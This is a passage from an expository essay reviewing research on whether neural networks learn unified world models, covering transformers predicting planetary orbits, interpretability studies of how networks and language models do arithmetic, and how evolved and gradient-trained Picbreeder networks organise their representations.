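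Î(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = −average over *D* of [*m*_D(*x*ᵢ) − *m*_D(*x*ⱼ)]²

A score near zero means the network gives the two inputs nearly the same answer whatever the task. Vafa and colleagues calculated the same score for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. They grouped pairs of inputs by the oracle's score and plotted the network's average score for each group. If the network extrapolated from the true state as the oracle does, the points would fall on a 45-degree line.

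The network's curve was far from that line. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

This comparison was somewhat unfair to the network. The star barely moves in these simulations, so a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path, and even a network that had learned the physics could not infer the planet's mass from it. The oracle, however, receives that mass as an input. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move visibly and their paths do reveal their masses. They also made the test easier by labelling two moments in each sequence and asking only about the rest of that sequence, but the curve was still poor.

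### Five formulas for one force

Force is a simple function of the state, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict it. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of the Sun's eight planets and had the network predict the rest. They rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, so the predictions didn't require any masses. The network only had to predict forces that point at the Sun and weaken with the square of the distance, but its predictions were poor.

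They then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems and tested it on 1,000 more. To help it allow for each test system's masses, they included two labelled moments from that system in the training data. Finally, they used symbolic regression to relate the network's predictions to the two masses and the distance. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas:

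| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of these formulas leave out distance. The network trained on bodies of similar mass gave *m*₁/e^*r*, which is also wrong but does decrease with distance. Three general-purpose language models did poorly on a smaller version of the test.

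Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the evidence for many laws is weaker than the evidence against a single law. All five samples were random selections of 1,000 predictions by the same fine-tuned network on the same test set, so any law the network applied consistently should have appeared in all five. The disagreement among the formulas shows only that no short formula fits the predictions well. A collection of local rules would produce that result, but so would a single complicated function or a lot of random error. Some of the formulas look like noise. The fourth swings up and down many times with tiny changes in mass, if *m*₁ is the planet's mass as a fraction of the Sun's.

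By contrast, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions for all five samples. Yet the oracle didn't contain Newton's law. It averaged the forces of the two labelled states most similar to the new one, so it was essentially an interpolating lookup table. Recovering a single law from a system's outputs therefore doesn't show that the system uses that law, and failing to recover one is more informative than succeeding.

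### Kepler's ellipses inside a transformer

*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Ziming Liu and three colleagues, attributes the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Each token starts as a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones. After training, the direction in the token representations that best matched the real coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. Liu and his colleagues argue that a network that represents position so poorly can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

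In small experiments with sine waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of bins, *V*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, roughly as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Halving the number of bins removed about 60% of the remaining error, though the benefit of more data shrank in larger experiments.

A poor map at the input is probably only part of the explanation. Every bin still has its own token, so later layers could work out where each one is, and a network that predicts positions this accurately must have something close to that information. Rounding positions to bins also hides the force in any few consecutive weekly positions, so only a longer stretch of the orbit reveals it. Each bin is about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun). Over a week, the Sun's gravity pulls the Earth about 0.0145 units, roughly the width of one bin,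 away from where it would have been if it had repeated the previous week's movement. For Jupiter, the shift is about 27 times smaller.

Liu and his coauthors replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates. This change alone made long forecasts much worse, because small errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to its own errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

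They then varied the context, the number of past positions the network can see. They used linear probes to look for the force's strength and components, and for quantities that describe the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes and the direction in which it is elongated.

| Context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

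The paper calls the long-context network Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve. It calls the short-context network Newtonian. At intermediate context lengths, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew.

### What the Newtonian network learned

For short time steps, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

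**r**_next ≈ 2**r**_now − **r**_previous − *GM* Δ*t*² **r**_now / *r*³

where *M* is the star's mass, Δ*t* is the time step and *r* is the current distance. The first two terms continue the planet's previous movement, and the last is the effect of gravity. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the third accurately has to compute something equivalent to that last term, since nothing else is missing.

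Finding force in the network's activations is therefore less surprising than it seems. Rearranging the equation makes the force a weighted sum of three positions, except close to the star, where the steps are too coarse. The network takes two of these positions as input and outputs the third. A linear probe can compute a weighted sum, so it could find the force in almost any network that does this task well.

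The more lawlike network was also less accurate. Longer contexts gave lower errors, which the paper attributes to the geometric method being more robust to noise. This is plausible because the best noise level in the forecasting tests was 0.1, while gravity shifts a planet at distance 1 by only 0.04 per step. Two noisy positions give very little information about such a small shift, but with a hundred, much of the noise can average out.

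A more serious limitation is that *GM* was fixed at 1 for every orbit, so the experiment didn't test universality, which is much of what separates Newton's law from a rule for one solar system. A network that sees only two positions has no information about the star's mass, so it must make the same prediction for every mass and can be right for only one. It would have needed at least three positions to work out the strength of gravity in the data of Vafa and colleagues, where the stars' masses varied. Only the network with the long context could in principle have learned to adjust to a new star.

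The researchers chose which quantities to probe beforehand, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They speculate that generalising to radically new cases requires a model of the mechanism. They showed that their Newtonian network encodes force, but they did not fine-tune it on a new task, so they did not test whether it reuses its knowledge of the state, which is the question Vafa and colleagues had asked.

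Their reply still shows that a network that hasn't learned Newton's law may have learned another compact model, such as fitting an ellipse to the orbit. The original result therefore doesn't imply that the network learned a bag of unrelated rules. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several world models can do equally well when the only task is predicting planets' motion. He compares this to a person who judges where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations.

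### Reading the force without retraining

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment with a 109-million-weight transformer and tokens, but left the network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from it. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force and an average error of 24.5%. The correlation was only 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions, and 0.05 for the network's own predictions after full fine-tuning.

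The probe did best on a late layer, which is further evidence that the network can compute physical quantities despite the poor map in its token representations. Fine-tuning changed the later layers most. It weakened the encoding of the planet's speed and distance but not of the masses. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions were so strongly reversed that they amounted to a repulsive force.

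These results make a good case that the network contains information about force. They don't show that fine-tuning itself caused the network's failure, because the probe learned from examples with many different stars, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate for fine-tuning that is five times the one Vafa and colleagues chose for their force vectors, and a higher rate changes the weights more. The single star mass can't explain the five wrong formulas, though, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on varied stars for that test.

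It is also doubtful that the probe found Newton's law. Symbolic regression on its output gave 1/*r*² plus a remainder that depends on distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law, the star's mass multiplies 1/*r*², so doubling the mass doubles the force at every distance. This is not generally true if the mass appears only in a separate term. On the real planets, the probe was usually accurate, but its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus and its average error reached about 70% for Uranus.

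Internò and colleagues derive a bound implying that a linear probe should succeed whenever a network predicts well and the probed quantity isn't too nonlinear. If that is right, a probe for force succeeds mostly because the network predicts accurately, and its success is little evidence of whether the network has one law or many.

Their concern about fine-tuning is well founded and applies in both directions. In simulations of exploding stars, which the original networks predicted badly, the probe correctly detected almost no information about the gas's energy. Full fine-tuning reduced the error from 140% to 18%, apparently by teaching the network the answer.

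### Learning force from a few labels

The most recent follow-up returns to the question of reuse. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained several versions of a similar transformer on 100,000 one-planet systems, a hundredth of the original number. They kept the 7,000 bins but changed what the network had to represent or predict:

- The relative version predicts how a planet moves relative to its star.
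- The temporal version must also predict how its internal representation of each body will change by the next time step.
- The pairwise version is a relative version with an extra module that proposes each movement from the distance and relative motion between bodies.
- The angular-momentum version must also report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit.

They then fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces. A cosine of 1 means the predicted force points in the true direction, and 0 means it is perpendicular to the true force.

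| Version | Forecast error | Force direction | Force direction, star's mass doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Relative | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Relative and temporal | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Pairwise | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The forecast error is the mean squared error in position, in squared astronomical units. The last column uses the same networks as the column before it, without further fine-tuning.

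Better forecasts did not reliably make force easier to learn. The pairwise version had the lowest forecast error but the worst force directions in the table, even though its extra module, like Newton's law, calculates each movement from the separations between bodies. Perhaps the module contributed so much to the forecasts that the rest of the network, from which the researchers read the force, had less need to represent it. Training a network on force labels from the start didn't help either, as that version scored only 0.28 when it later learned force from a few labels.

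Even the best score, a cosine of 0.54, is low for this task. It corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, although the network is given the positions of the planet and star and the force simply points from one to the other. The force results also come from a single training run of each version. As Christou and colleagues acknowledge, the direction of the force doesn't depend on the star's mass, so the last column tests whether the networks still work on an unfamiliar system, not whether they have learned how mass affects gravity. Their results for the strength of the force were inconclusive, because the plain version did better with one way of averaging and the relative and temporal version did better with another.

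### Is Newton's model simpler here?

Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit in these data each have five adjustable numbers. Kepler's uses four for the size, elongation and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it. Newton's uses four for the planet's position and velocity, which have two coordinates each. The fifth number depends on the star and is the constant in Kepler's third law for Kepler's description and the star's mass times *G* for Newton's.

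Newton's model has the shorter description. The rule for one time step fits on a line, whereas a Keplerian program has to reconstruct the ellipse and work out how far along it the planet will be. The second part means solving Kepler's equation,

*M* = *E* − *e* sin *E*

for *E*, an angle that gives the planet's place on the ellipse. Here *M* grows steadily with time and *e* is the ellipse's elongation. No ordinary algebraic formula gives *E*, so a program has to approximate it.

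Kepler's model takes less computation over long intervals, however, because it gives a planet's position at any date directly. Newton's rule needs short steps, and a planet like the Earth goes halfway round its star in six months. A transformer with 12 layers has little room to work through those steps, so Kepler's model may suit it better despite being the longer description, as in Finzi and colleagues' experiments with cellular automata. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so a network that copied their program exactly would never compute a force.

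The great advantage of Newton's laws is that they apply to many kinds of motion, but the models gained almost nothing from that generality in training, because every orbit was an ellipse and no planet disturbed another. Liu expects more varied tasks to favour Newton's laws, since continuing an ellipse doesn't help predict chaotic motion.

The original data would still allow a direct test of unification in Myrvold's sense, where one phenomenon carries information about another. Many of the sequences contain several planets, and the orbit of one can be used to work out the strength of the star's gravity, which affects all the others. A network with a unified model should therefore need fewer observations to predict a second planet's orbit if it has already been given the first. Replacing the first planet's orbit with one from a heavier star should also change the network's forecast for the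 second in a predictable way. A network that fitted each ellipse separately would show neither effect. A network that had learned only Kepler's rule relating periods to distances would also pass, so distinguishing that rule from Newton's law would require planets that noticeably disturb one another.

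## One mechanism or several: how networks do arithmetic

The orbit studies probed and retrained their networks, but none traced the whole computation from past positions to forecast. Researchers have come much closer to doing this for arithmetic, so it is a good case for examining whether a network's answers come from one mechanism or several.

A network's mechanism is unified if one circuit produces its answers in every case, and disunified if separate circuits handle different cases. For example, a language model might use one circuit for "2 + 5" and another for "two plus five". It could also be partly unified, with one circuit doing the addition and separate ones reading the digits and the words.

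We can't tell from outputs alone which of these is true, just as we couldn't tell the two tic-tac-toe programs apart. Errors help a little, but a model that fails on "two plus five" may have a working addition circuit but be bad at reading number words. Researchers therefore switch off part of the network to see which cases fail, or copy activations from one case into another to see whether the answer changes to match.

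### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after training on 30% of the addition table. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. It represents numbers as points on a circle, so sums wrap round at 113.

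Take two numbers *a* and *b*, a modulus *P*, and a whole number *k*, called the frequency. Let *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The network then does the following:

1. It represents *a* as the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and *b* as the point (cos *wb*, sin *wb*).
2. It combines the coordinates to get the point for *a* + *b*, using two trigonometric identities:
   cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
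   sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*
3. It gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
4. It does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to work by hand. There, 5 + 4 = 9, which wraps round to 2. With *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives

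(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

(−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for 2. With *k* = 2, every number is twice as far round the circle, and the same steps give a different set of scores:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
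| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either circle alone would give the right answer, 2, a lead of only 0.38. The two waves reinforce each other at 2 and partly cancel everywhere else, so together they give it a lead of 1.60.

This reinforcement matters more when the modulus is larger. With *P* = 113 and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

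Several checks support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 are well approximated by simple combinations of sines and cosines at a single frequency, and replacing them with those formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components had been mostly noise.

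The circuit has five parts working in parallel, but it is unified because every part contributes to every sum, whether the numbers are large or small, odd or even.

The same network also shows that outputs can be misleading during training. It had memorised its training examples by about step 1,400, and its losses on both familiar and new sums then stayed flat until step 9,400. But Nanda and colleagues found that the network was relying more and more on the circular method during this period. Removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on sums it had memorised. It succeeded on new sums only afterwards, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

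### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks can use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers that both add perfectly modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which controls how much information a transformer takes from each part of its input. In the other, they fixed the attention to take the same amount from every part. The network with ordinary attention seemed to use the method described above, which they call the clock. The clock requires multiplying coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*, which attention can do.

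The network with fixed attention averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, at

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line gives the answer. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza because the region closest to each line looks like a pair of opposite slices. Finding the right slice takes only absolute values, which are easy for a network's ordinary neurons to compute. The score for a candidate *c* is approximately

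|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 give 2. On the first circle, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other and their average is close to the centre. On the second circle, the factor is 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 3 + 6, so a sum with a small factor on one circle can have a large factor on the other.

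The networks behaved much as these formulas predict. For each main circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

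The pizza algorithm is slightly less unified than the clock algorithm because each of its circles handles some sums better than others, as a heuristic does. All the circles still follow the same rule.

Other networks fit neither description neatly. Zhong and colleagues thought some might use the clock on certain circles and the pizza on others. By their strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and 6–12% of the deeper ones, placed numbers on circles. Some of the rest arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

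### One algorithm or one description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

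A network can do something similar without exact remainders. In the modulus-7 example, the first circle gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives positive scores to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups "approximate cosets". They prove that neurons which follow a simple wave respond to such groups, and that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number grew in the same way in trained clocks, pizzas and plainer networks. Because the method doesn't need exact remainders, it also works for prime moduli such as 59 and 113, which have no smaller factors to take remainders by.

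This may unify only our description of the networks, not the networks themselves. A vague enough description would cover any two algorithms, which is why Kitcher required patterns to be stringent. This description has some content, because networks could have used far more frequencies than it predicts, and some do. The simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers, use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer changes this. They also describe their algorithm as a template that leaves the details open, and accept that very different circuits could carry it out.

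Even a perfect template wouldn't show that any one network is unified, in the sense of using one circuit for all its cases. Finding the same method in two separately trained networks shows only that training tends to lead to that method. The proposal matters most for a network that mixes clock and pizza circles. If McCracken and colleagues are right, that network is running one algorithm with some variation in its parts, rather than two unrelated algorithms.

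Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They re-examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the combined inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc expected from the pizza rather than the ring expected from the clock.

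This is good evidence that the two networks begin in the same way, but they still differ. Zhong and colleagues found that the score of the right answer depended strongly on the gap between *a* and *b* in the fixed-attention network, and much less in the other. Whether the two run "the same algorithm" depends on how much of the later computation has to match.

A poor choice of description can also make a simple mechanism look complicated. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is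 6. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 4 × 5 = 20, which is 6 modulo 7. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be doing addition on a circle.

### Heuristics in language models

Small networks trained on one operation are under little pressure to learn anything else. Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and early studies found that their mechanisms were less orderly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B. In that model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, where neurons in the second half of the network raise the score of the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for this step.

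Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to any subtraction whose answer is between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to other properties, and 158 gets the highest score because many of them each raise its score a little. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable pattern of this kind. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

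For each arithmetic operator, about 45% of the important neurons mattered only for that operator, and the rest also mattered for at least one other.

The word "heuristics" may make the method sound more haphazard than it is. The network narrows down an answer by its approximate size and its remainders, which is much like what the modular networks do. Each rule covers a range or a remainder, so the rules could have a short overall description, like the 1,036 patterns in Othello. Matching neurons to patterns one at a time would not reveal that description.

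In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one pathway estimates that the sum is about 92, while others work out that it ends in 5 and, more precisely, in 95. The rough estimate and the last digit would be enough together, since 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, but neither would be enough alone. The model therefore combines several pathways within each sum rather than using separate methods for different sums.

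When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This doesn't match the pathways they found.

### Sharing a circuit across contexts

The clearest evidence that a language model reuses one arithmetic mechanism comes from questions about dates and times. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though its activations arrange the months in a circle, which would lead one to expect it to move round that circle, as the clock algorithm does.

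Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activations between problems. When they copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and the success rate for such transfers was close to its normal accuracy on months. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it answer an ordinary addition problem with 14. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because sums of months never have a hundreds digit. The model also uses this mechanism for weekdays and hours.

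A set of 28 neurons in one layer does much of this addition. They form groups, each of which tracks the sum in cycles of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10. None of these lengths is the natural cycle for months (12) or weekdays (7). The mechanism is therefore unified across tasks but, like the circuit for modular addition, has several parallel parts within each task.

When the model answered questions about months incorrectly, it had often done the shared addition step correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month. Moving its activations from these questions into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For the month twenty months after October, that sum is 30. Testing only the model's answers could easily have suggested that it couldn't add months.

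*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found the same three attention heads at work in several tasks in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model is asked to write a sentence of a given length ending in a given word, these heads compare the current position with the target and respond more strongly as the end approaches. They are also at work in other tasks, including laying out tables in plain text and predicting the ends of tweets quoted in news articles.

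In some of these tasks, the length is not stated. In one experiment, the model read two random strings of 30 to 50 characters and then part of a third. The researchers replaced its activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters, and the model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same geometric arrangement to determine where to break lines, though the two models don't share a circuit.

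Models seem to stop sharing a mechanism across problems when only the wording changes. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the same additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they defined a model's circuit as the 1% of neurons that contributed most to its answer.

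| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are also in the other, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Models with more overlap were better at sums in English words (*r* = 0.75) and Spanish words (*r* = 0.58), but the trend for Italian was not statistically significant.

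The pattern also held for individual sums. When a model barely used its numeric circuit on a sum in words, it almost always got the sum wrong. Using the circuit made a right answer more likely but didn't guarantee it. The model's uncertainty about its next word predicted whether it would be right at least as well as its use of the circuit did. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that two formats could use the same neurons for different computations, so overlap is only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm. Still, the result suggests that disunity hurts performance in practice, since a model can have a good method for addition and not apply it.

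A model shouldn't use the same circuits for every task. Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested parts, so one circuit could in principle work out the structure of both. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models, and the circuits for analysing structure in one were of limited use in the other. The study used a single method for finding circuits and looked mainly at the first word or number of each answer, so it could have missed sharing later in the answer.

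### Two views of parallel mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz fit results like these into a three-tier account of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature connects the many appearances of a thing, as when a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts and tracks how they change, as the Othello network does with its board. Principled understanding, the highest tier, consists of a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts with the principle behind them. Their main example is the circuit for modular addition.

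A model that reaches the highest tier may still use mechanisms from the lower ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run at the same time and vary greatly in quality. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. This suppressed the model's recitation of memorised text and made it worse at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived, so the network had evidently contained both mechanisms for memorisation and mechanisms for reasoning.

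Beckmann and Queloz see this mixture as a defect, at least for anyone deciding whether to trust a model, partly because a bad circuit can outweigh a good one. Researchers have found circuits that correctly process the logical form of an argument, and others that respond to whether its content is plausible. A model is therefore more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than a valid one with absurd premises. People are prone to the same mistake, but Beckmann and Queloz think we have a distinctive ability to notice our shortcuts and override them with simpler principles.

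Parallel mechanisms can also make sense because a transformer has a limited number of layers, but each layer has thousands of neurons working simultaneously. Estimating a sum's size while working out its last digit takes fewer successive steps than carrying from column to column. Running several copies of an imprecise method also corrects errors, as the circles in the modular networks do.

The number of mechanisms is therefore a poor measure of disunity. It matters more whether they work together on every case, as the five circles do, or push the output toward conflicting answers. By that standard, Claude's pathways for addition are fairly well unified, and the circuits for judging arguments are not. The sums in words show a different kind of failure, in which a model has a suitable mechanism but often doesn't use it.

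## Organisation: reusing shared structure and separating independent parts

A program that draws a face could use one routine for both eyes and another for the mouth, each with its own settings. It would reuse shared structure, because whatever the eyes have in common appears only once. It would also separate independent parts, because someone could widen the mouth without changing the eyes.

A program that draws a face can reuse shared structure without separating independent parts, or the reverse. If one routine draws both eyes but a single number sets both the size of the eyes and the width of the mouth, the program reuses structure without separating the parts. If the left eye, the right eye and the mouth each have their own routine and settings, the program separates the parts but doesn't reuse anything. Enlarging both eyes then takes two changes, and an improvement to one eye doesn't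 carry over to the other.

All three programs can draw the same face. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced terms for the same differences in neural networks. A representation is fractured if it splits a single concept into disconnected copies, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. The paper compares a fractured entangled representation to messy code full of copy-pasted logic.

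Description length captures only part of good organisation. Duplicating a routine makes a program longer, so a preference for short programs encourages reuse. But using one number for both the eyes and the mouth makes the program slightly shorter, so the same preference can discourage separation. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that the most compressed version of a network that draws a skull might have no way to open the jaw, because a single picture doesn't require one.

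### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then made the next 15 by changing weights, combining parents and occasionally adding neurons. There was no target picture, and visitors could continue from pictures that other people had published.

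These networks are unusually easy to inspect because their only input is a position in the picture. A researcher can therefore display everything a neuron does as an image by colouring each pixel according to the neuron's activation there.

Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and rearranged it into standard layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull. The training used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After 100,000 steps, the second network's skull looked the same as the first's.

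In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct neuron images, because many of its neurons pass on an earlier neuron's image. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches of fine detail, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output, after 12 layers.

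The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight makes the skull open and close its mouth and another makes it wink, while the rest of the picture stays mostly unchanged. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the skull and usually breaks its symmetry. These tests can reveal both shared structure and separate parts. If the two sides still match after a change, they probably share a mechanism, and if only the mouth changes, it is separate from everything else.

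Images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. The trained butterfly network encodes the left and right wings separately. The evolved apple network has a weight that swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained apple network, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem.

### How far the comparison goes

Three pictures are a small sample, and Kumar and colleagues judged the networks' organisation by eye. They also chose which weight changes to show. They say they looked for examples from both kinds of network that were flattering but representative, and they published the full set so others can check. They cite a systematic 2018 study that found well-separated controls were common in Picbreeder networks. This makes it less likely that the three evolved networks are flukes, but there is no comparable survey of networks trained to draw the same pictures.

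The trained networks might also be better organised than they appear when examined one neuron at a time. Suppose one direction in a layer's activations represents the eyes and another represents the mouth. If one neuron carries the sum of the two and another carries their difference, both neurons' images will mix eyes with mouth, but adding or subtracting the images would separate the two features again.

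Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they redrew the trained skull network's layers along their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The images looked only slightly tidier. Second, they changed many weights together in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on which directions the neurons correspond to. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations, while the trained one still produced distortions.

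Another reason to doubt that the trained networks' symmetry was merely hidden is that any weighted sum of symmetric images is symmetric, so a layer with only symmetric features would look symmetric along every direction in its activation space. But a layer could still mix symmetric features with asymmetric ones. Researchers could look for the symmetric ones by finding the directions in which activations at mirrored pixels agree, which would measure symmetry numerically instead of by eye.

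The type of neuron doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Picbreeder networks use an unusual mixture of functions, including a symmetric bell curve that lets a single neuron produce symmetry, but the trained networks had the same functions available. Networks trained with only standard neurons were still disorganised.

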